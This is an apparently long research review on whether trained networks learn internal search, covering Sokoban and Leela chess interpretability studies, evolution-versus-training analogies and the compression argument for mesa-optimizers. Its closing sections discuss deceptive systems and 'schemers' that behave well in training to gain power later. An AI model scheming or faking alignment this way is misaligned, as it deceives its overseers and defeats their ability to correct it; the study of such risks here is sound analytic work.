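Games provide better evidence that networks learn to search without special training data. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in planning procedure or model of the rules. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

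Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. To look for plans, they trained simple classifiers to predict which way a box would next leave each square, using the network's activity at that square. These did far better than similar classifiers given only the board.

The classifiers also showed plans forming. The network extended several paths at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one level, it first planned a shorter route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. Changing the network's representation of the plan changed its moves to match, which is evidence that the plan determined what it did. The plans emerged in training around the time the network began to benefit from extra computation before a move.

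In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same type. For each direction, the network keeps several grids of numbers, called *path channels*. A high number at a square in a "right" grid means a box on that square will move right. The network first raises the numbers next to boxes and targets. With each repetition, its weights extend these short paths by a few squares, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The weights for turning are weaker than those for going straight, so a path tends to turn only when something blocks it.

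Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase its last few steps, so another route can take its place. If a square has two possible directions, each weakens the other until only the stronger remains. The network usually settles on shorter paths because their two ends meet sooner.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by erasing what the channels had stored from the previous step. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels explains only part of the gap, since erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the rate by 41.3%. Editing the channels for box movements made the agent take a different action, chosen by the researchers, in 86.3% of attempts. They also found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks trained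 from different starting points.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, and there is a good case for this because it builds several candidate paths and selects among them. The maze network that worked like dead-end filling never compared routes. It is less clear that the network represents an objective. They liken the strength of a path to an estimate of its value, but path strengths do not reflect the 0.1-point penalty for each move in training. The network favors short paths because of how its search works, not because an internal score penalizes long ones. It therefore fits the 2019 definition only if an objective can be partly built into the search procedure.

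### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. It combines the network with a separate search program, but the network alone plays very well from a single forward pass, with a rating over 2600 on the website Lichess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search program and asked whether the network looks ahead by itself. Its training somewhat favored looking ahead, because the network learned to match the results of searches by an earlier version of the engine.

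Jenner and colleagues used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a smaller network did not, each with one winning move. In each puzzle, the player makes the first move, the opponent replies, and the player makes the third move. If Leela looks ahead, it should have information about the third move when it chooses the first. Leela handles each of the 64 squares separately, so they could look for this information on the square where the third move ends.

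In one test, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the smaller network. They then ran Leela on the original board, replacing its activity for a single square with the activity from the altered board. Replacing the activity for the third move's square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's square, the most important other square lowered the log odds by only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

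Another test examined attention heads, which carry information between squares. One head has 4,096 links, one for each pair of squares, and often connects the third move's square to the first move's square. Cutting that link alone lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 together. Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a knight. Stopping the heads for the third move's piece from carrying information out of that move's square lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. This suggests that Leela uses these heads to compute what the piece could do next.

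Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the third move from Leela's internal activity before the first move. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a classifier trained on a network with random weights.

These tests show that Leela looks ahead along one line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares different lines, which they would call search. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that it does. In puzzles with two good continuations, altering the squares that mattered for one often made Leela choose the other. Cruz also found signs that Leela looks ahead to the fifth and seventh moves, although the signal for the seventh was weak.

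The mechanism varies a lot between positions. The attention head that links the third move to the first was most important when the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved. Such captures are common in the puzzles Jenner and colleagues selected, where the first two moves end on the same square 83% of the time, compared with 47% before the selection. Leela's look-ahead may therefore consist of several specialized mechanisms rather than one procedure that works in every position.

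### How general are the learned searches?

All these networks handle new problems, but each has a narrow range:

| Network | What can vary | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity, Ye and colleagues | The graph | 9 steps with two layers, 27 with three |
| Path finding, Saparov and colleagues | The graph, the start and the goal | 14 steps after training on up to 12 |
| Star graphs, Xu and colleagues | The labels, the number of branches and the target | Up to 8 steps |
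| Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues | The walls, boxes and targets | Whole levels of 10 by 10 squares |
| Leela, Jenner and colleagues and Cruz | The chess position | Clear for the third move, weak by the seventh |

The path-finding network comes closest to general-purpose search because it takes the goal as input, so one can retarget it by naming another node. But it can only find paths in small graphs. The Sokoban and chess networks handle more complex problems, but their goals are fixed and much of their machinery depends on the rules of one game.

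A learned search can sometimes go further than its training required. Taufeeque and colleagues made the Sokoban network's path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong, and the network then solved a 40-by-40 level. Without this change, its longest paths were unstable. As with the star graphs, the basic step was general enough for larger problems, but training had not equipped the network to repeat it that many times.

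### Forgotten puzzles

A network can find the right move by looking ahead and still play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the move that Leela would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. Its rating rose from about 600 after the first of its 15 layers to 1,117 after the twelfth and 2,268 at the end. In many puzzles, however, an intermediate layer had the winning move and the final output did not. Using selection criteria much like those of Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these *forgotten puzzles* and 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved.

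Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests for look-ahead on these positions to check whether Leela's look-ahead had failed and the intermediate layers had found the right move by chance. They found the same pattern as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. A classifier could predict the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. They also looked at puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and still had the correct move ranked first just before the last layer. In 29.9% of these, cutting the link from the third move's square to the first move's square removed the correct move from first place. So in a good share of cases, at least, the intermediate solution depended on looking ahead.

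In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution that Leela rejected involves a sacrifice, meaning that the player gives up material to gain something better. Leela usually played a quiet move instead, even though almost half of these puzzles end in checkmate. In 97% of these puzzles, Leela estimated a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move it chose.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favor safety. They scored every legal move with hand-written measures from an older chess program, such as how exposed each king is. The early and middle layers tended to favor attacking moves, while the late layers tended to favor moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

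They then *steered* the network by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity to push it in a chosen direction. Steering Leela just before the last layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 gained and 129 lost. Random patterns had much less effect.

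The 71.7% is good evidence that a preference for safe moves contributes to the override, but it probably overstates how often steering restored what look-ahead had found. In the general set, steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved without it. These make up roughly 240 of the 519 puzzles gained, calculated from the published percentages. Puzzles tend to have bold solutions, so steering Leela toward bold moves helps even when no layer had found the solution.

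The training objective does not explain the override. Leela's network learns to match the search program's choices, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that program on the forgotten puzzles, it devoted an average of 93.1% of its search effort to the correct move. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the network toward the solution. Most likely, they never came up in training, and caution was usually sensible in the positions that did.

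Caution also remains useful in many puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues restored the search program, the last layer's suggestions made the search more efficient in puzzles that the network had already solved. The full engine also eventually found the forgotten solutions, but it needed more search than it would have with suggestions from the second-to-last layer.

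## How far does the comparison between evolution and training hold?

Natural selection has reduced nervous systems, and gradient descent has replaced general circuits with memorized answers. The causes are only partly alike. Each factor that makes neural tissue costly or useless to an animal has a rough counterpart in training:

| Factor in animals | Nearest counterpart in training | Where the match breaks |
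|---|---|---|
| Energy used by neural tissue | Weight decay and limited capacity | A standard forward pass takes the same computation whatever its circuits do |
| Stability of the niche | Task diversity | Developers can put old tasks back into the data |
| Length of life | Length of an episode or input | Weights carry over to the next episode, but most of what an animal learns dies with it |
| Help from a host | Tools, or answers supplied in the input | A host evolves defenses, and a user can take a tool away |
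| Decay through disuse | Weight decay, and other tasks overwriting the circuit | Random mutation doesn't damage idle weights |

### Capacity instead of energy

The comparison is weakest for energy. A cavefish that no longer maintains its eyes needs less food, but a standard network that loses a general circuit takes just as long to run as before. A layer that turns 1,000 numbers into 1,000 others performs a million multiplications in every forward pass, and ordinary hardware still performs all of them if training shrinks half the layer's weights to zero.

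When a network loses a circuit it doesn't need, it gains capacity, because other circuits can use those weights. With weight decay, it also gets a smaller penalty. The smaller penalty was the advantage in ungrokking, the closest counterpart in training to an animal's loss of neural tissue. There should therefore be less pressure to remove an unneeded circuit from a network with plenty of spare capacity and little weight decay, however much computation the circuit takes.

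A fixed limit on computation can still lead training to disfavor search. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that search makes poor use of the computation and memory a network has. But the network only has to stay within those limits, and it gains nothing from using less.

The lifetime row matters because an animal can't inherit its parents' memories. If the facts it needs change from one generation to the next, it has to learn them itself. A network's weights can store such facts permanently, so in-context learning competes with in-weights learning, an alternative that animals mostly lack.

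Tools may play a similar role in training to help from a host in evolution. If a language model always has a calculator during training, its own weak arithmetic causes no errors, and so produces no gradient that would maintain an arithmetic circuit. This is a prediction from how gradients work, not an experimental result.

If training uses weight decay, such a circuit could disappear quickly once the model stops using it. With a step size of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, an idle weight shrinks by 0.01% per step, so it halves about every 6,900 steps. After 100,000 steps it would be about 1/22,000 of its original size.

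### The genomic bottleneck

A genome is far too small to list the connections in a large brain. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador named this mismatch the *genomic bottleneck*. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), he argued that evolution has to compress the wiring diagram to fit it in the genome.

A small animal's genome has room to list every connection between its neurons. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, calculate that the roundworm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons, needs about 90,000 bits to record which neurons connect. Its genome can hold up to 200 million bits, about 2,000 times as many. For the human cortex, they estimate that a full list would take 100,000 to a million times more information than the genome contains. *Lost in translation* uses a more cautious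 estimate of one bit for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, which is still about 17,000 times more than a genome of 6 billion bits can hold.

A human genome therefore has to specify rules for growing a brain. One compact option is a learning procedure, because a single rule for strengthening connections can apply to trillions of synapses, and experience fills in the details. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) argues that the genomic bottleneck favors compact developmental programs and reusable modules over hard-coded circuits for particular tasks.

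Gradient descent has no such bottleneck, because it adjusts every weight directly, even in a network with a billion of them. Weight decay and simplicity bias still favor compact solutions to some extent, but the network doesn't have to be built from a description thousands of times smaller than itself. This is a good reason to expect evolution to favor compact learning procedures more strongly than gradient descent does.

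Compact rules need not be general, however. "Connect to your four nearest neighbors" is compact but isn't a way of learning anything. Zador thinks most animal behavior comes from the genome rather than clever learning, although inborn wiring also helps animals learn fast. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disagrees about the emphasis. Replying to CuriousApe11 (2023) in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, he says evolution mostly designs an algorithm that learns within a lifetime. He places Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby in the opposing school.

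Shuvaev and colleagues tested what a bottleneck does to artificial networks. A small network played the part of the genome. It received the labels of two neurons in a larger network and returned the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the larger network for a few steps, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, used its output as the larger network's new starting point, and repeated the cycle. Their aim was to minimize

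$$J = E_0(G) + \gamma H(G)$$

where $E_0(G)$ is the error of the larger network before it does any learning of its own, $H(G)$ is the complexity of the genome $G$, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. In practice, they chose a size for the genome and then minimized the error.

A genome of about 2,000 parameters generated a network of about 600,000 that recognized 94% of handwritten digits at "birth", compared with about 98% after full training. But the generated networks did not learn faster. On a set of color photographs, they started well ahead and then improved along the same curve as networks that began with random weights. A genome trained on digits slightly slowed learning to recognize clothing. The clearest benefit for a new task came when networks went from photographs to house numbers and reused only the early layers.

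This is only weak evidence that a bottleneck doesn't favor learning, because $E_0$ rewards performance before learning. Midler and Vazquez rewarded performance after learning and got networks that learned much faster, even though those networks inherited every starting weight directly. So what selection rewards may matter more than the size of the genome.

Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, applied the bottleneck to learning rules. A Hebbian rule changes the connection between two neurons according to their activity, and in earlier work each connection could have its own rule. Palm and colleagues made many connections share a few rules, hoping that the agents would cope better with changed environments. The agents performed poorly, apparently because it was hard to find good rules and assign them to connections at the same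 time. Other researchers managed to reduce the number of rules by grouping similar ones. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) discusses one such method, which merges similar rules and then evolves them again, but describes it as computationally demanding and hard to scale up.

### Do single examples reward generality less?

Natural selection acts on a mutation's overall effect across the huge number of situations an animal meets in its life. Gradient descent calculates which weight changes would reduce the error on each training example, then averages them over a group of examples called a batch. A change that helps with only one example therefore still contributes to the update, while a mutation that helped only once in a lifetime would have little effect on survival. If this argument is right, evolution favors general methods more strongly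 than training does.

Averaging makes the argument much weaker, as a simplified model shows. Suppose there are $N$ training examples. One shared weight reduces the error on all of them at rate $s$. Each example also has a private weight that reduces only its own error, at rate $m$. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the average error, which is $s$ for the shared weight and $m/N$ for each private one. The average error then falls at a rate proportional to

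$$s^2 + N\left(\frac{m}{N}\right)^2 = s^2 + \frac{m^2}{N}$$

The shared weight contributes more once $N$ exceeds $(m/s)^2$. Even if a private weight helps its own example 100 times as much as the shared weight does, the shared weight contributes more with over 10,000 examples. The same holds if the network sees one example at a time instead of in batches, because every example pushes the shared weight in the same direction, but only one pushes each private weight. Real circuits don't divide neatly into shared and private weights, and a general method still needs enough different examples to gain the advantage.

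Gradient descent can also coordinate many changes at once. If a network has two copies of a module whose output is useless unless the copies match, a mutation that improves only one copy does harm, but gradient descent can improve both together. An unfinished essay, *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that gradient descent calculates each weight's change as if the others stayed the same, so it is unlikely to build a loop whose parts are useful only together.

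Both arguments are partly right. Gradient descent can change many weights at once, but only if a small step already helps. In the star-graph experiments, a search that traced back only part of a branch did no better than guessing, and networks failed to learn long searches directly. Natural selection has the same difficulty with a structure that is useless until it is complete.

The essay's other argument is that a gene can act countless times during a life, while a weight in a standard transformer is used at only one step of a forward pass. A mutation can therefore set up a repeating process more easily than a change to a weight can. The author first withdrew this argument, saying in comments that it was apparently wrong, after finding a paper in which transformers seemed to carry out something like gradient descent internally. The author later returned to it because the paper's result concerned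 a simplified one-layer transformer trained on very particular problems.

A longer training episode is more like a lifetime. If a model writes thousands of words of reasoning before it receives a score, it uses the same weights thousands of times, and a method that helps at many points can raise the score more than one that helps once. Longer episodes also make feedback sparser, as it is in evolution.

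Sparse feedback may be a better explanation for why evolution tends to build learners than the supposed weakness of single examples. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* compares evolution to running a business when the only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. The owner gets that single bit for billions of decisions and can't tell which were mistakes. Evolution has the same problem with behavior, and a brain that learns from more frequent signals, such as pain, can solve much of it. When gradient descent can trace each error to the weights that caused it, an inner learner is less necessary.

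### The dispute over human evolution

Some AI forecasts rely on a comparison with human evolution. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicts a *sharp left turn*, in which an AI's abilities suddenly become much more general and the methods that had kept it safe stop working. Supporters of this idea often point to humans, whose abilities grew enormously in a short time by evolutionary standards.

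In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that the jump in human capabilities had a cause that AI training lacks. Animals learn throughout their lives, but almost all of what they learn is lost when they die, and only their genes pass to the next generation. Culture allowed humans to pass on some of what they learned. Pope conservatively assumes that a brain makes two learning updates per second, or about 1.2 billion over 20 years. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

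Unlike evolution, developers don't run billions of learning steps, throw away the result and then slightly adjust the starting point. Pope notes that a method called MAML did train networks to be good starting points for further learning, and used 10 to 40 times more computation for this inner learning. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner learning and got about the same performance. Pope also denies that people's use of contraception is evidence that trained systems will pursue the wrong goals in new surroundings. In his view, the analogy needs one trained system that moves to a new environment, but a modern human is a new training run on different data.

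Jan Kulveit doubts this history. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* points out that animals already pass on information by teaching, imitation and changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. In two regions of the monkey cortex, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another perform the same action, which could support a lot of imitation. If passing on knowledge was so valuable, it is odd that evolution had left most of the benefit unused. Kulveit suggests that culture may instead have started a second evolutionary search, which found things like fire and symbolic communication. One commenter replied that without symbolic language, animals can't pass on much general knowledge by any of these means. Pope answered that any fuller explanation would still have to include the huge amount of learning that earlier generations had lost.

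Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, makes a more general objection. If human abilities had grown gradually over millions of years, and people consciously tried to spread their genes, that would surely have made a sharp left turn seem less likely. What actually happened must therefore make it seem at least somewhat more likely. Pope replied that such a world is almost impossible, and that the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio

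$$\frac{P(\text{human jump} \mid \text{general causes})}{P(\text{human jump} \mid \text{no general causes})}$$

where "general causes" are features of optimization that would also produce a jump in AI. Pope puts both probabilities near 1, because culture would have caused the human jump anyway, so the jump is no evidence either way. Kulveit's doubts matter here because they lower the bottom number. If it is 0.8, the ratio is 1.25, which makes human history weak evidence for a jump in AI instead of none.

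Some people defend the analogy by comparing evolution with developers instead of gradient descent, but Pope rejects this too, because developers choose training methods for very different reasons. The comparison seems partly right for energy, since developers pay for computation and often prefer a smaller model. But they choose among whole models and don't select against individual circuits.

Byrnes also thinks evolution is a poor analogy, and proposes another in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes the new analogy as an intelligent designer who sets up the first humans and then leaves them alone for 100,000 years. The important question is then how much an inner learner can do before the outer process corrects it. This question is more useful than whether training resembles evolution overall, because the answer can differ between training methods.

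### What the animal cases can establish

A comment on *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* objects to rejecting an analogy over differences that are irrelevant to how it is being used. The differences between evolution and training don't matter much when the comparison is used only to refute a claim about what optimization always or never does. A single animal lineage that lost its nerves or its adult brain is enough to refute the idea that prolonged optimization always increases cognition, and the existence of humans is enough to refute the idea that it never produces general reasoning.

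We can't use the animal cases to estimate how often training will reduce cognition. Biologists have paid special attention to striking losses, so the known cases are not a random sample. Even a complete count of gains and losses would depend on food, predators and hosts, which have no close equivalents in a training run. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares this kind of reasoning to estimating the casualties of a particular war from the fact that most wars have fewer than a million. Almost any direct evidence about that war would be more informative. For neural networks, the direct evidence comes from experiments such as those on grokking and in-context learning, where the outcome depended on the variety of the data and the efficiency of the competing circuits.

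## Does the pressure for compact solutions favor inner search?

The best-known argument for expecting mesa-optimizers is that search is a compact way to store complicated behavior. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the second part of their 2019 work, argue roughly as follows:

1. Some tasks demand a complex *policy*, which is a system's whole pattern of responses to the situations it meets.
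2. Base optimizers tend to favor learned algorithms with low complexity.
3. Other things being equal, training therefore favors a compressed version of the complex policy.
4. A search procedure is such a version, because it encodes how to find good actions instead of listing them.
5. Training therefore favors systems that search.

Chess has far too many positions for a network to store a move for each, but looking ahead through possible moves, guided by rules of thumb, is a short strategy that covers them all. Step 1 fails for tic-tac-toe, where a few simple rules give perfect play. Step 3 doesn't help a classifier that has to learn random labels, because they have no pattern to compress.

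Hubinger and colleagues find it plausible that a process looking for the shortest source code would produce an optimizer, but say this is less clear for realistic machine learning. Some recent writers omit this caveat. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing AI systems, lists compression among the pressures that make mesa-optimization likely in capable systems, and adds that encoding a policy directly would take exponentially more parameters. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says more modestly that a model facing varied inputs can gain by planning an answer instead of memorizing one for each situation.

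Both compare search only with memorization. The wall follower in the maze example neither searches nor memorizes, and its program was a quarter the length of the search program. So step 5 doesn't follow from step 4 alone. It also requires search to be more compact than any heuristic that performs about as well.

### Tuning in training or searching in use

The 2019 work has a second argument, based on the variety of tasks rather than on compression. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options, so three bits pick one option out of eight. Training can use its bits to tune the system's responses directly, or to build a system that does some optimizing itself on each problem.

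Let $P$ be the total number of bits that training supplies, and $N$ the number of kinds of problem, each of which needs a completely different policy. Let $x$ be the number of bits the trained system applies to each problem, and $f(x)$ the number of training bits it takes to build a system that can do this. Hubinger and colleagues assume that training settles on

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right], \qquad f(x) \le P$$

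The tuning has to cover all $N$ kinds of problem, so each gets only a share of it. The system's own optimization goes entirely into the problem at hand. As an invented example, take $P = 10{,}000$ and $f(x) = 10x^2$:

| Kinds of problem | Bits per problem from tuning | Bits per problem from the system itself | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 999.75 | 0.5 | 1,000.25 |
| 100 | 97.5 | 5 | 102.5 |
| 400 | 15 | 20 | 35 |
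| 1,000 | 0 | 31.6 | 31.6 |

The argument is weakest in assuming that each kind of problem needs a completely different policy. The same rule, keeping one hand on the wall, can work in a thousand mazes, and tuning it improves performance in all of them at once. For such mazes, $N$ is closer to 1 than to 1,000. Counting training tasks can therefore greatly overstate the pressure toward search.

A trained system also has limited computation, so $x$ has a maximum. If the system in the last row could apply at most 5 bits to a problem, the best division would be 9.75 bits from tuning and 5 from the system itself. Search would still help, but heuristics would supply about two thirds of the bits.

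Hubinger and colleagues name several other conditions that affect whether mesa-optimizers arise. Memory that lasts from one step to the next favors them because it gives a search more time to finish. Tasks that involve people also favor them, since a network that learns to predict how people plan might reuse the same machinery to plan for itself. Compression like the genomic bottleneck would also favor them. Narrow tasks work against mesa-optimizers. Search that programmers build in, such as the tree search in chess programs, also works against them because the network then has less need for its own. A penalty on running time favors useful rules worked out in advance, during training. Developers in 2019 also used far more computation to train a model than to run it, which favored heuristics.

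Their last condition is *reachability*. Gradient descent moves in small steps, and each step has to improve the result or at least not worsen it much. But a search procedure may be useless until a large part of it is in place.

### Search within a fixed budget

In his 2022 essay *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov objects that the compression argument leaves out how much computation a short program can take to run. He suggests that human programmers look for the shortest program that solves a problem exactly because their time is worth more than the computer's. With unlimited computation, that program is usually some kind of search. An extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it is in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but it takes an average of 3.6 million shuffles to sort ten items and 2.4 quintillion to sort twenty.

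When a network is trained, by contrast, its architecture sets fixed limits on computation and memory. In Vendrov's example, these are 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters to get the best approximate answer within those limits. Search uses computation and memory that could have gone into better heuristics, and Vendrov doubts that gradient descent favors short descriptions strongly enough to make up for this.

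The objection is stronger against wide searches than against narrow ones. Suppose the quality of a network's proposed plans follows a bell curve, and the network can identify the best plan. On average, the best of 10 plans is 1.54 standard deviations better than a typical one, the best of 100 is 2.51 better, and the best of 10,000 is 3.85 better. Going from 100 plans to 10,000 takes a hundred times as much computation, and a heuristic that improved every proposal by 1.34 standard deviations would do just as well. But if evaluating a plan takes little computation, comparing ten plans instead of using the first gives a large improvement for little work.

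Vendrov limits the objection to search that evaluates many candidates. Gradient descent might still produce systems that steer toward a goal as a thermostat does, perhaps with several levels of control. He also makes an exception for domains with few regularities, such as randomized mazes. If there are no shortcuts, no heuristic does better than search, and even a weak preference for simplicity could be enough to favor search.

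Vendrov gives AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, as an example of skill without search. It very likely doesn't evaluate many possibilities before it acts. He was less sure about the network inside AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, but expected that it doesn't search either. The later research on Leela, whose design follows AlphaZero's, suggests he was at least partly wrong, since Leela's network looks several moves ahead and seems to compare lines of play.

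### Heuristics that serve many goals

John Wentworth, who wrote the essay on general-purpose search, made two replies to this kind of objection. First, heuristics can be general too. Dropping constraints yields heuristics for many problems, so a network doesn't have to learn each heuristic separately. Second, those heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, straight-line distance is a useful guide for nearly all of the 2,450 possible one-way trips between fifty places in a town.

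A standard algorithm called A* shows how this works. It always explores next the point $n$ with the lowest value of

$$g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the length of the best known route from the start to $n$, and $h(n)$ is a quick estimate of the distance that remains. Suppose the goal is ten cells east of the start on an open grid. Breadth-first search may have to label up to 221 cells before it reaches the goal. With straight-line distance as its estimate, A* explores only the 11 cells on the direct line. Vendrov treats heuristics as competitors of search, but here a heuristic makes search affordable.

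Wentworth's other reply is that large problems often contain smaller problems of the same kind. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle might pass through Sacramento, which leaves two shorter routes to find. A procedure that accepts any start and goal can find both. A network can therefore benefit from a search that accepts new goals, even if the network's final goal never changes.

Vendrov accepted much of this. He called general recipes for heuristics a strong argument for expecting something like A* inside trained networks, and he came to think such algorithms were substantially more likely despite the extra computation. He accepted the argument from smaller problems only for recurrent networks, because a standard transformer would need a separate copy of the procedure for each further level of search. He still thought the compression argument was wrong for current machine learning.

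### Do small weights mean short programs?

The remaining disagreement is about step 2. Wentworth argues that a policy that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary, so more settings of the network implement it and training is more likely to find one. Suppose every weight is either 0 or 1. A policy that fixes 100 of the weights takes up $2^{-100}$ of all possible settings, and one that fixes 120 takes up $2^{-120}$, so the first is about a million times as common.

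Vendrov thinks that networks generalize because gradient descent finds functions with a small norm, which need not have short descriptions. In the comments on *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, he gives the example of a network made of a single square table of numbers. Almost every such table has no description shorter than itself, so the pull toward short descriptions would be negligible. He says it would matter a great deal to his view if small weights and short programs were roughly equivalent.

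Musat's theorem is an equivalence of this kind for looped networks, which supports Wentworth's side for those networks. But it ignores running time, so it doesn't answer Vendrov's point about a fixed budget. Musat also found that if the weights of a very large looped network are drawn independently at random, either almost no network has a small norm or almost every network fails to produce any output. Counting random settings therefore doesn't easily yield a preference for short programs. Musat calls this result partial and notes that earlier research on networks without loops was more encouraging.

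Even if training were proven to favor short programs, we would still need to know which programs count as short. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out that description length depends on the language of the description. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but the title is enough to specify it for a reader who has memorized the play. They propose measuring how much a program adds to the information one already has, and say the evidence that modern AI systems behave roughly this way is preliminary. By this measure, search could be a long program for a network with random weights and a short one for a network that already contains a path-finding circuit. Learning to search for one purpose might then make it much easier to search for another, although they don't test this.

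The architecture also affects how compact a search can be. Ma and Sojoudi prove that to run depth-first search with written steps on dense graphs of $N$ nodes, a one-layer transformer needs a size of at least about $N^2$, while two layers need only about $N \log N$. Size here combines the number of attention heads, their width and their numerical precision. For 1,000 nodes, ignoring constant factors, one layer needs a size of at least a million and two layers need roughly 10,000.

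### Would penalizing running time prevent search?

If a penalty on running time discourages search, developers might use one to prevent mesa-optimization. Evan Hubinger and colleagues speculated that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger later argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that such a penalty would not guarantee safety.

The argument is about *deceptive* systems, which behave well in training so that training will keep them, and then pursue something else. A deceptive program has to spend time checking whether training is over, which an honest program doesn't need to do. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had therefore conjectured that the fastest way to solve a problem never involves deception.

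Hubinger's counterargument needs two assumptions. The first is that for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit trains a model and then runs it. This could be true of tasks like classifying an image using training data supplied with it. The second is that for at least one of these tasks, the model the circuit trains is deceptive.

Hubinger then combines all the tasks into a single task that begins by picking one of them at random. Doing well on the combined task means doing well on average across the set, so the same circuit is the smallest for both. That circuit behaves deceptively whenever the bad task is picked. The penalty keeps the outer circuit small, but nothing makes the circuit apply the same penalty to the models it trains.

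One commenter pointed out that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive" and would work for any other property. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the assumptions, and the first is doubtful. Another commenter argued that the smallest circuit shouldn't contain any search, because one could replace the search with the answer it finds. Hubinger replied that a table of answers grows with every new task, while a learning algorithm stays the same size. It is hard to think of anything better than gradient descent, for instance, for finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. The commenter agreed about tables but still expected very good heuristics to beat learning on any reasonably structured set of tasks.

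Vendrov also doubts that the first assumption holds for modern tasks, and adds in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* that gradient descent doesn't select for the smallest circuit anyway. If the assumptions hold, a penalty on running time can't completely rule out search or deception. It could still make both less common, and the proof gives no estimate of how often either would occur.

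### How much would extra reasoning cost?

The disadvantage of extra reasoning may also be too small to affect what training produces. In the report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tries to estimate it for *schemers*, models that seek high reward in training as a way to gain power later. A schemer has to work out that this strategy serves its goal and watch for a good moment to act. But many different goals would motivate scheming, so training could settle on a particularly simple one.

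Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers and up to 10,000 serial steps, in which deciding to play along takes ten steps, or 0.1% of the total. A simpler goal would save at most about a millionth of the parameters, or 0.0001%. He therefore guesses that the drawback of the extra reasoning outweighs the benefit of the simpler goal. But the percentages measure different things, steps and parameters, and he invites others to work out how they trade off.

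The estimate depends heavily on the size of the network. In Vendrov's example of 50 serial steps, the same ten steps would take up 20% of the total. This would be less of a disadvantage if the network could do other useful work at the same time, but the reasoning would still need weights. Carlsmith notes that, for this reason, a disadvantage in speed can also show up as a disadvantage in complexity.

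Both effects could easily be too small to matter compared with other influences, such as how early developers stop training. Carlsmith calls this tolerance for small inefficiencies *slack*. The experiments suggest that the amount of slack varies, since a fairly small disadvantage removed in-context learning from small transformers but not from a 12-layer one.

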